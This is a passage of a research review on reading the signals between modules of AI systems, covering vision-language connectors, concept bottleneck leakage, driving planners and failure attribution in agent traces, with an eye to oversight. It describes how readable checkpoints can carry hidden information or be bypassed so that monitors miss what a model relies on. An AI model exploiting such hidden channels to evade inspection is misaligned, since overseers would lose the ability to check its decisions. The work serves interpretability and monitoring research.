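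The model still wrote reasonable captions, so the translation into language had to happen later. Schwettmann and colleagues traced it to neurons inside the language model, mostly in layers 5 to 10 of 28. Switching off the 6,400 neurons that contributed most to a noun in the caption cut that noun's probability by 80% on average, while switching off the same number of random neurons made little difference. On this evidence, an inspector should have looked inside the language model rather than at the boundary.

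### Reading image tokens with words in context

Krojer and colleagues tested 15 models. They made nine by training connectors between three language models and three image encoders, leaving everything else frozen, and the other six were released models. They sampled 100 image tokens per model and read each one at several layers. They then gave GPT-5 the picture, with a box around the relevant area, and the five words closest to the token. A token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that at least one word fitted.

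Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with words in context, 32% with vocabulary vectors and 24% with the logit lens. In the nine trained models, the figure for words in context was usually between 60% and 85% at every layer. The released models varied more:

| Released model | Interpretable, average over layers | Range over layers after correction |
|---|---|---|
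| Molmo-7B-D | 86% | – |
| Molmo-72B | 78% | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55–62% | – |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55–62% | about 50–80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33–35% | about 50–80% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 33–35% | about 50–80% |

In three models, a few stored vectors had become the nearest match for most image tokens, regardless of what the picture showed. In a correction from November 2026, Krojer and colleagues removed these false matches by rescaling each dimension separately for image and text vectors. The tool had therefore caused most of the two largest gaps in readability.

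GPT-5 agreed with the researchers' judgements in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. But the standard was generous, because a word also counted if it named a related idea or something elsewhere in the picture. Two further experiments show the effect of this standard. A connector that had seen only 800 training examples scored 12%. Another, trained only to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, scored 38% with generic words such as "background" and "outside". A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that a person could identify what is in 70% of the patches.

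Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, used a much stricter standard. They took image tokens from inside labelled objects and checked whether the object's name was among the five nearest vocabulary tokens. It was for only about 2% of tokens at the connector's output and about 10% after the seventh layer. This standard is too strict for most purposes, since a zebra token that reads as "stripes" would fail. But for an inspector who wants a list of objects, the share of useful tokens is closer to 2% than to 68%.

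Fan and colleagues also found that about 40% of image tokens carry no information specific to the image. Removing the largest such group, about 30% of all tokens, raised LLaVA-1.5's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7. Removing the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. An inspector could therefore ignore a large share of the image tokens.

The change in method probably explains much of the difference from the 2023 results. Krojer and colleagues found that connector outputs most resemble text vectors from the language model's middle layers, often layers 8 to 16, rather than the input vectors that Schwettmann and colleagues used for comparison. The 2023 model's unusual design is a less likely explanation, because tokens in the newer study were just as readable with a linear connector and were still readable with an image encoder trained without text. The choice of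 language model also matters. In models built on OLMo, 34% to 62% of tokens were interpretable even with the older comparison to input vectors. The newer study did not include the 2023 model among the 15 it tested, so that model's connector output may still be unreadable.

### The connector compared with other layers

For OLMo paired with the image encoder CLIP, Krojer and colleagues report that 71.0% of image tokens were interpretable at the connector's output and the language model's first layer, compared with 71.4% in deeper layers. Earlier in training, tokens were more often interpretable at the boundary than in deeper layers (67% compared with 17% after 8,000 examples), but the difference had disappeared by 48,000 examples.

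The similarity is unsurprising because the frozen language models changed image tokens slowly. Halfway through the model, an image token's vector often still had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with its original version, while text tokens often fell below 0.4 within four layers. An inspector gains little by reading the vector at the connector rather than ten layers later if it has barely changed by then.

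This comparison covers only the layers after the boundary, because the image encoder's vectors lie in a different space from the stored text. Probes can cover both sides of the boundary. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026), researchers showed models greyscale pictures and trained linear probes to identify the object and its usual colour (such as yellow for a banana). In Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, the probes did poorly in the image encoder and better after the connector. In PaliGemma, their performance changed little.

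By the data-processing inequality, the connector can't have added information about the picture, so it must have made existing information easier for a linear probe to use. A more complex probe might have found the same information in the encoder. For those two models, then, a simple probe works better at the boundary than in the module before it, but the layers after the boundary share this advantage.

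The best layer also depends on what the inspector wants to know. In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) used independent component analysis, which splits vectors into statistically independent directions without using a vocabulary. In Qwen3-VL, some directions responded to broccoli or zebras, some to the upper left of the picture, and some to black surfaces. Words describe position poorly, so the earlier tools would tend to miss it.

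The researchers counted a direction as belonging to an object category if most of its 100 strongest tokens came from that category. Such directions were common in the early layers of all three models tested and rarer in the middle layers. They became common again in the later layers of LLaVA and Gemma, but not of Qwen. Directions for position became much more common in Qwen's later layers. A drop in the count doesn't prove that the model lost information, since the information may be spread over several directions.

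These models, like MolmoAct2, place the image before the user's words, so a monitor can't use the image tokens to identify which part of the image matters for the answer.

### What the connector loses

A message can be readable and still omit something important. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured how much connectors change the relations between pictures. For each picture x, they found the k most similar pictures using the encoder's vectors, repeated the search with the connector's output, and calculated the overlap:

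$$R(x,k) = \frac{\lvert N_{\text{before}}(x,k) \cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k) \rvert}{k}$$

If seven of a picture's ten neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 0.7. The abstract's figure of 40% to 60% of neighbours changing applies to LLaVA and Idefics2, but in Qwen2.5-VL nearly 90% change.

To find out whether the change does harm, Li and colleagues searched a collection of bird photographs for others of the same species:

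| Model | Neighbours kept | Success within first five results, before connector | After connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | 39% | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 11.7% | 26.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL's connector changed the images' nearest neighbours the most, yet its output was much better than its input for finding similar birds. Neighbours can therefore change without information being lost. Li and colleagues suspect the improvement came from training Qwen's encoder together with the rest of the model.

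They also trained a second network to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the connector's output, and treated the error in each patch as a sign of information lost there. In one example, LLaVA gave "18" as the fifth number in a picture when the right answer was "8", and patches showing that number were among the ten with the largest errors. Across a set of photographs taken by blind and partially sighted people, larger errors in the patches needed for an answer correlated with lower accuracy for LLaVA. For Idefics2, larger errors anywhere in the picture correlated with lower accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relation.

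The abstract's claim that the loss reliably predicts where models struggle is too strong. Besides the null result for Qwen, the correlation between reconstruction error and caption quality was weak for LLaVA (about −0.1) and only somewhat stronger for Idefics2 (about −0.2). Small print and cluttered scenes might also be hard to reconstruct and to answer questions about even if the connector loses no information.

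Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rebuilding network may also contribute to the error. When they replaced the 27-million-weight rebuilding network for LLaVA with a 40-million-weight network of a different design, the average error rose from 0.050 to 0.237, although the connector was unchanged. LLaVA's connector also outputs four times as many numbers as it receives, so its output size doesn't force it to discard information. Idefics2's connector outputs only about 40% as many numbers as it receives, which makes real loss more likely.

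A connector's output can be readable even when the connector has lost some details of the picture. For example, a token may still be readable as "number" after the connector has blurred an 8 into something like a 3. GPT-5's test in *LATENTLENS* would not detect that loss, because a token passed if one word fit. A connector can also lose some details while making the rest easier to use, and Qwen's bird results look like an example. An inspector who reads the connector's output can therefore learn roughly what reached the language model, but needs the original picture to find out what was lost.

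### Driving models without an object list

Some recent driving models are single networks trained end to end to turn camera images into a planned path. They may not produce an object list for an inspector to read. Many of them generate candidate paths and use a scoring module to choose one, so the vector that enters the scoring module is a boundary signal, but its contents are unlabeled. Two teams trained sparse autoencoders on such vectors in 2026.

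In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a planner that uses one front camera. It condenses the image, the car's recent motion and a route command (straight, left or right) into 384 numbers, then uses them to generate and score 50 paths. The researchers found four groups of autoencoder features that tended to be active together. The most active group indicated the route command in 98.3% of scenes.

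That figure is a poor measure of how well the car interprets the road, because the command is one of the planner's inputs and is included in this vector from the start. The accuracies for each command also imply that the command was "straight" in roughly 80% to 90% of scenes, so always guessing "straight" would have scored well. The command and the car's past motion, both of which an overseer already knows, accounted for two-thirds of the variation in the features. The image accounted for the rest, mostly in combination with the other inputs.

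When the researchers edited a green traffic light to red, a few features changed sharply and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. They then strengthened individual features that had responded to red lights, stop signs or pedestrians, and found that a feature's response was a poor guide to its effect on braking. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation between response and effect was only 0.17.

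Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, read the vectors entering the scorers of two other driving models, GTRS and iPad. They found groups of features for junctions, for following other vehicles and for straight roads. Some features for a car ahead also influenced GTRS's score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars often queue at red lights. Someone who saw only a good traffic-light score might wrongly assume that the model had detected the light.

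Switching off three features raised GTRS's overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593. The original model, without the autoencoder, scored 0.524. The score for progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the car apparently became more cautious. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three features for their influence on the scores, not for a known meaning. The experiment therefore shows that the planner uses this signal, but not that people can interpret these three features.

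An autoencoder's list of features may also leave out details that affect the driving, even when it captures nearly all of the signal. The study's autoencoder reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the signal, yet inserting it lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.497. A smaller one reproduced 98.1% and lowered the score to 0.418. The effect wasn't consistent, since one larger autoencoder raised the score to 0.552.

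Neither team showed that the scorer's input is easier to read than other points. Gagvani and colleagues trained autoencoders at four depths but looked for groups only at the last. Motzkus and Bernhard chose their layer because it was compact and fed the scorer directly. Those are good reasons to start there, but they didn't compare it with other layers. Both teams also tested planned paths against recorded or partly simulated scenes, so it is unknown how the altered features would affect a car whose driving changes the situations it faces next.

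### Readable signals that the receiver ignores

Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the information they read from the signals affects a model's output about a picture. A tool can read a signal correctly even if the next module does not use it. In the robots, for example, internal vectors identified the requested object while the arm moved to a different one.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the same problem in image networks that count objects. Probes read the count accurately from the object tokens in the last layer, but patching those tokens did not change the networks' answers. The networks had presumably already passed the count to the token they answer from. A monitor placed where the probe was most accurate could have reported the right count while the network gave a wrong one.

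Image-language models can also contain an answer they fail to give. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) found right answers in the middle layers of three models that then answered wrongly. Patching whole layers gave no sign that this information influenced the output, although one small component of one model had an effect. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) used probes on models that had to combine several facts. The probes were better at identifying the parts of a solution than at predicting whether the model's final answer would be right, so finding all the right parts is weak evidence that the model will combine them correctly.

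A signal can be important even if no tool can read it. In the middle layers of the counting networks, patching the object tokens changed the answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them. The probes may have been too simple, or the tokens may have carried intermediate results that the network later used to compute the count.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026) compared probes with damage tests on several versions of an image-language model that computes intermediate vectors before answering. In some versions, probes read the answer much better at the point where the model begins to answer than in the intermediate vectors. Those versions' performance tended to drop most when the researchers removed or slightly disturbed the intermediate vectors. An overseer who ignored these vectors because the answer wasn't visible in them would have missed a signal the model depended on.

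## Experiments that build a narrow or readable boundary on purpose

Engineers can train a network to produce readable signals at a chosen point, instead of searching for such signals after training. They can also limit how much information passes that point. Both approaches can reduce performance, and neither automatically rules out hidden information.

### A message made of named concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied networks with two parts. The first part turns an input into scores for a list of named concepts, and the second turns those scores into a label. The second part receives only the concept scores, so someone inspecting them can see everything that passes between the two parts. For knee X-rays, the concepts were ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the label was the severity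 of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. For photographs of birds, the concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the label was one of 200 species.

The researchers compared three ways of training. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels while g learns separately to predict them. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's scores. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

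$$\sum_i \Bigl[ L_Y\bigl(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\bigr) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\bigl(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\bigr) \Bigr]$$

where L_Y is the error in the label y, L_Cj is the error in concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts matter. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary network trained only on the labels.

| Training | Error in X-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
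| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck didn't increase errors on X-rays, but it did on birds. It also made the concepts easier to read. Linear probes on the ordinary network got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the concept scores. This supports building a readable boundary rather than looking for one afterwards, though it compares two different networks, not two points in the same network.

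At run time, a radiologist who sees that the network has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that score, and f will then produce a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the recorded labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with birds, but that result is optimistic because the researchers had given every bird of a species the same attributes, so a corrected attribute partly revealed the species.

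Corrections can also make predictions worse. In a jointly trained X-ray model with a small λ, replacing all the scores with the true values slightly increased the error. Training had put so little weight on the concepts that the scores matched them poorly, so the true values differed from the inputs f had been trained on.

### How concept scores leak

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that a concept score can carry information unrelated to its name. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct answer for both concepts was always no. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, a network given only those answers would be right half the time. The network that received the concept scores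 was right 69% of the time.

The scores are probabilities, and some digits look more like a 4 than others do. Suppose a typical 9 scores 0.03 for "is a 4" and a typical 0 scores 0.0001. Both scores mean "not a 4", but a second network can use the difference to tell the digits apart. This happened even though the first part had learned nothing about odd and even numbers, because the experimenters used sequential training.

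In terms of mutual information, a concept score Ĉ leaks information about the label Y if

$$I(\hat{C};Y) > I(C;Y)$$

where C is the true concept. In the digit example, C never varies, so the right-hand side is zero. An accuracy of 69% on a balanced yes-or-no question implies that the scores carried at least 0.11 bits about the answer, out of a possible one. A score can also leak information about a different concept j, in which case I(Ĉ_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j).

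Joint training rewards the first part for leaking information that improves the final prediction. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. On a ranking measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the true values of those two concepts allow a score of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third number.

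Rounding each score to yes or no removes most of this detail. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the digit experiment and got 67.3% accuracy with probabilities and 50.5% with rounded answers. Rounded concepts can still leak, although *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) states that models using them cannot, by definition. If the first part mistook some 9s for 4s, its wrong answers would reveal that those digits were odd. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that a modest number of meaningless, randomly defined yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than they expected.

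The inequality can miss leakage when a score loses some information about its own concept while gaining other information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure what the scores add for someone who already knows the true concepts:

$$I(Y;\hat{C} \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat{C}, C)$$

They estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts alone and another on both the concepts and the scores. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimate mostly rose and fell with the true amount. But it also depended on the type of classifier and was sometimes negative, which is impossible for the real quantity. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the classifier failed to detect the leakage.

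### A penalty on everything except the concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage results from how these models are trained. The training objective rewards each score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding other information. In principle, one score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

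Their remedy adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\gamma \sum_j D_{KL}\bigl(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\bigr)$$

z_j is the signal for concept j, and the penalty measures how far its distribution for an input x is from one that depends only on the true concept c_j. In practice, this pushes the signal towards 3 when a yes-or-no concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. The model also adds random noise, which blurs the small differences between one 9 and another. A larger γ makes the penalty stricter.

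To measure leakage, the researchers left some properties of each picture out of the concept list. They then calculated the share of uncertainty about those properties that the signals removed, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck with versions that use the penalty at two strengths. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain simple scenes, and the other three datasets contain photographs of everyday objects, birds and animals.

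| Data | Leakage: ordinary | Medium penalty | Strong penalty | Accuracy: ordinary | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 46.0% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 32.2% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.1% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.1% | 88.7% |

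The penalty eliminated the leak in the simple scenes, but accuracy fell sharply because the listed concepts contained little information about the label. The ordinary models had been getting the right answers largely from information outside those concepts. Almudévar and colleagues regard the lower accuracy as evidence that the penalty works.

The remedy was much less effective on photographs. Even the strong penalty removed only about a twentieth of the leakage on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when pictures vary a lot. Mistaken concepts may be part of the reason, because the models got about 15% of the CIFAR-10 concepts wrong, and a consistent pattern of mistakes carries information about the picture.

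The penalty made corrections more reliable. In ordinary concept models, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error, presumably because overwriting a score also erased the extra information it carried. Models with a weak or medium penalty generally gained the most from corrections. On the animal photographs, where there was little leakage to begin with, all the methods responded about equally well to corrections.

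### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, June 2026) argued that eliminating leakage makes these models impractical. Concept lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. If the list lacks "scales", for example, reptiles are hard to recognise, however well the network predicts the other concepts. To be accurate anyway, the model has to pass the missing information to its second part by some other route.

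Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The message must hold the relevant information that the concepts lack, and each concept must have its own part of the message, so that someone can correct it without disturbing the rest. To encourage this, training adds the term

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L_Y\bigl(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\bigr)\bigr]$$

where g(x | C := c) is the message after someone has replaced every concept score with its true value. The model therefore has to give the right label when a person has corrected all the concepts, which teaches it to make use of corrections.

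The main test used bird photographs and only 22 concepts. A model that sent the 22 concept scores plus 500 unlabelled numbers to its second part identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model that sent only the concept scores. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, and the model with the unlabelled numbers gained more from corrections. Similar models with large unlabelled channels had barely responded to corrections when trained without the extra training term.

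Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two non-leaky models trained from different random starts. The leaky model therefore gave similar prominence to the concepts, but they may not have decided the answer, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The 26-point difference in accuracy suggests that the unlabelled numbers often mattered.

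The paper also argues that a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions either if its concept list is incomplete. But explaining why a bird is a crow is different from explaining why a model answered "crow". If the second part of the model receives only concept scores, those scores fully determine its answer, right or wrong. If it also receives 500 unlabelled inputs, an inspector can't account for the answer from the concepts alone.

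Forbidding leakage may cause many more mistakes when the concept list is short, but allowing it means readers can't be sure they have seen everything that influenced the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage might help a model exploit misleading patterns or make corrections less reliable under new conditions, but treats misleading patterns as a general problem of neural networks. These cases may matter most to someone overseeing a system, who most needs a readable message when conditions are unfamiliar.

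### Compressing what a driving planner sees

No practical list covers everything that matters on a road, but engineers can narrow the channel between perception and planning without specifying what it carries. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues tested this in a car with six cameras in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (March 2026). The car's perception module turns the images into a top-down grid of the surroundings, with 100 by 100 cells that each hold a learned vector. The planner can attend to every cell.

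The researchers first hid the outermost 20% of the grid on the left and on the right. They then merged square blocks of cells into single vectors, limiting each vector's length so that it could not store everything in the block. They tested the planners on 220 short routes in a driving simulator, where each decision affected what the car saw next. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for violations such as collisions. The last column gives the average distance between the planned and recorded paths.

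| Grid the planner received | Vectors | Driving score | Routes driven successfully | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 66.9 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| 100 × 60 | 6,000 | 72.4 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| 50 × 30 | 1,500 | 75.0 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| 25 × 15 | 375 | 82.6 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| 20 × 12 | 240 | 66.4 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

Cutting the message to 375 vectors raised the success rate by 21 points, although the path error barely changed. A designer who checked only how closely planned paths matched recordings would have missed nearly all of the benefit. Cutting the message further, to 240 vectors, eliminated the gain.

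Holtz and colleagues suspect that the planner with the full grid had learned to act on memorised landmarks. In the examples they examined, it attended strongly to distant or hidden cells that had no bearing on the manoeuvre. Hiding the sides of the grid from an already trained planner raised its success rate from 36.4% to 41.4%, which suggests that those cells were misleading it. The compressed version didn't solve the problem completely. Even the best final model, trained on more data, ran red lights in 19% of its failed drives.

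The benefit was smaller on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving data, where undoing the merging lowered the score from 86.6 to 85.6. Holtz and colleagues also warn that the same compression may not suit motorways, where a car must see further ahead.

The smaller message only partly helps an inspector. Its 375 vectors have no labels and each summarises 16 cells, so an inspector would still need a probe or an autoencoder to interpret them. An optional layer also lets the planner sample the original grid near its intended path. With that layer in use, the compressed vectors would not contain everything the planner receives. Developers can also have reasons to compress that are unrelated to oversight. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, discusses a similar step in a planner called DrivoR as a way to meet limits on time and memory.

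### Readable outputs that the planner never receives

*PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier driving system, designed for speed, that produces several readable outputs. Separate modules draw a map, predict where other road users will go, and mark which areas they will occupy. These modules and the planner all read the same grid of learned vectors, but the planner receives nothing from the other modules. Engineers can therefore switch the other modules off while the car is driving without changing the planned path. Switching them off made the system 2.77 times as fast as UniAD, an earlier design in which the modules depend on one another.

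A supervisor watching PARA-Drive's display would see information from the same grid that the planner uses, but not what the planner had taken from it. The display might show a cyclist correctly while the planner failed to respond to them. Changing the displayed map or deleting a predicted car would not affect the steering.

Training the readable modules can improve the planner even though it never receives their outputs, because the training makes the shared grid represent useful information. When Weng and colleagues trained the system without having it predict other road users' movements, the average path error rose from 0.57 to 0.86 metres and the collision rate from 0.20% to 0.60%. Without the map module, the planned path left the correct lane 3.0% of the time instead of 1.2%.

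The researchers also withheld the grid from the planner and gave it one module's output instead. They compared the module's finished, readable output with the learned vectors that the module uses to produce it.

| Source | Readable output: path error | Collisions | Learned vectors: path error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of road users | 1.10 m | 0.97% | 0.54 m | 0.14% |
| Map | 1.59 m | 1.22% | 0.58 m | 0.20% |
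| Occupied areas | 3.26 m | 1.85% | 0.78 m | 0.38% |

The planner did much worse with readable outputs, but no version received all three together, so the experiment doesn't show how well a planner could drive with a complete readable description. The learned vectors also did suspiciously well. The planner that received only the map module's vectors had a collision rate of just 0.20%, even though a map contains no traffic.

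The car's own speed may explain much of this. In the same study, a simple network given only the car's past motion, with no view of the road, had a path error of 0.56 metres and a collision rate of 0.20%. The learned vectors may have carried similar information, which a finished map would leave out. On turns and lane changes, the simple network's collision rate was 0.94%, compared with 0.14% for PARA-Drive. All of these tests compared planned paths with recorded drives, most of which went straight ahead.

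Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, removed modules from two other systems, VAD and UniAD, and tested them in a simulator where the car's actions affected what happened next. Removing the prediction of other road users' movements from VAD lowered the driving score from 31.9 to 19.7. Removing this prediction from UniAD lowered the score only from 30.7 to 28.8, but also removing the module for occupied areas lowered it to 17.2. Removing only the module for occupied areas raised UniAD's score to 35.9, because that module sometimes triggered a slow calculation just when the car needed to react.

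These planners receive signals from the other modules, so the results don't contradict PARA-Drive's ability to run without those modules. The results show that an output's importance depends on how engineers have connected it. They don't show that the planners used anything readable, because these systems pass learned vectors between modules, and removing a module also removes its vectors.

### What a designer can guarantee

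Restricting a message to 112 yes-or-no concepts guarantees, without any experiment, that it carries at most 112 bits about the picture. Limiting the number of vectors gives a much looser guarantee, because a single vector of 256 16-bit numbers can hold 4,096 bits. The right limit is also hard to choose in advance. MolmoBot lost almost no performance when its developers retrained it on three connections, while the driving planner improved with 375 vectors and got much worse with 240.

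A discrete format also removes the in-between values that let concept scores carry extra detail, but those values are sometimes useful. Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial task in which uncertainty about a concept was a clue to the label. Accuracy was 99.7% with probabilities and 51.9% with yes-or-no answers. It recovered to 95.2% when they ran the first part of the model repeatedly with some neurons switched off at random and averaged its yes-or-no answers. The loss can be larger when the concept list leaves out something the task needs. Almudévar and colleagues tested two designs on MPI3D that pass on only yes-or-no concepts, and both reached 24.2%, about the same as the model with the strong penalty.

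Neither limit guarantees that the concepts mean what their names suggest. If both parts are trained together, they can come to use the 112 yes-or-no answers to pass information that the concept names don't describe. Independent training removes the training pressure to do this, because the second part learns only from true labels and never adapts to the first part's outputs. On the bird photographs, it raised the error from 19.9% with joint training to 24.0%. Someone still has to check the concepts on new inputs, because the first part can be wrong.

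Removing every bypass guarantees a complete checkpoint and makes corrections more reliable. Koh and colleagues point out that if the second part can see the original picture, it may infer a concept from it and override a person's correction. Waymo's design gives up this guarantee by sending learned vectors alongside object records. How much accuracy a system loses by keeping the guarantee depends on how much the message leaves out. The loss was about 26 points in the test with 22 bird concepts. Engineers can check for bypasses without interpreting the vectors by tracing every input to the receiver, including any memory of earlier messages.

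## Records from multi-step agents and self-driving cars

Few working systems guarantee that a single message contains all the information the next module receives. But many record their messages, and people read the records after a failure. A record is useful only if it contains the relevant information and a reader can tell which event caused the failure.

### Finding the fault in an agent's trace

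*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model can find the fault in a trace. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs of three agent systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, while Magentic-One has a fixed team led by an orchestrator that decides which agent acts next. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, so the researchers treated its planning, coordination and tool use as separate components.

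A small program sat between each system and its language model and copied every request and reply, so the traces contain each component's full input as well as its output. An older benchmark, Who&When, recorded only outputs, so a reader can see what each agent wrote but not which instructions, earlier messages and tool results the next agent received.

Three people with experience of debugging such systems labelled the responsible component and the decisive step in each run. They defined the decisive step as the earliest one after which the run could no longer succeed:

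$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\,\}$$

Suppose a search agent reports a false date, and a verifier is responsible for checking dates. The run can still succeed until the verifier approves the date, so the verifier counts as the component at fault. Agreement between the annotators' first independent labels was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed.

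GPT-4o tried to recover these labels, usually by searching the trace and opening individual steps. Its input also included the correct answer to the task or, for software repairs, whether the tests had passed. The table shows how its accuracy depended on the record. The metadata include each agent's instructions and tools, as well as the system's design and code.

| Information available | Right component | Right step |
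|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and re-running | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract's improvement of "up to 76%" is the relative increase in step accuracy from 17% to 30%. Adding only the inputs to an output-only log raised step accuracy by 6 points and adding only the metadata raised it by 2, but adding both raised it by 13. A message is apparently much easier to judge when the reader also knows what its receiver was supposed to do.

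GPT-4o picked the wrong step in about two-thirds of runs, even with everything available. That is still far better than choosing at random among the 20 to 30 model calls in a typical Captain-Agent or Magentic-One run. When GPT-4o had full traces but not the correct answer to the task, which an overseer often lacks, its accuracy fell to 59.1% for identifying the component and 26.1% for identifying the step.

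Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. GPT-4o identified 8% of the early decisive steps, 19% of those in the middle and 52% of the late ones. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until several steps later, when another component fails to carry it out.

### Disagreement about which step to blame

Part of the difficulty is that papers define responsibility for a failure differently. *ReCast* (2026) assigns it to the earliest action whose correction would have made the run succeed, and Who&When uses a similar rule. In the example of the false date, correcting the search agent's report would have saved the run, so the search agent is responsible under this rule, but the verifier is responsible under TraceElephant's. The two agents were on opposite sides of the same exchange, and even a perfect log would not settle which was responsible.

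Experts also disagree when they have no rule for choosing between such steps. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three specialists to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one specialist, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Because the specialists could mark as many steps as they liked, some of these may have been minor mistakes that the others thought unimportant. But some disagreements were about strategy. For example, one specialist might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code.

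In and colleagues conclude that language models look poor at this task mainly because benchmarks count only one answer as correct. When they scored models on how well the models ranked the steps that specialists had marked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.44 on the longer runs, compared with 0.13 for random rankings. This measure rewards a useful shortlist, which may be all a developer needs. It doesn't show that the model could name the decisive step, and someone deciding which supplier's component caused an accident would need a more definite answer.

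### Newer models and methods

TraceElephant's main results come from GPT-4o, but newer models can get considerably more out of incomplete logs. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) gave several recent models the output-only transcripts of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the right step in 52.4% of the shorter runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of the longer ones. Earlier tests with GPT-4o had put step accuracy on the same benchmark at about 13%. The longer set is so small that a single run changes the score by 3.6 points, but the improvement is much larger than that.

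Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the internal activations of smaller models as they read the transcripts. When asked directly, Qwen 2.5 7B identified the decisive step in at most 14.3% of the shorter runs, while a probe on its activations identified it in 47.6%. The researchers infer that the activations contain information missing from the model's answers. However, the probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model was not. It may have learned patterns in the benchmark, such as where in a run the decisive step usually falls.

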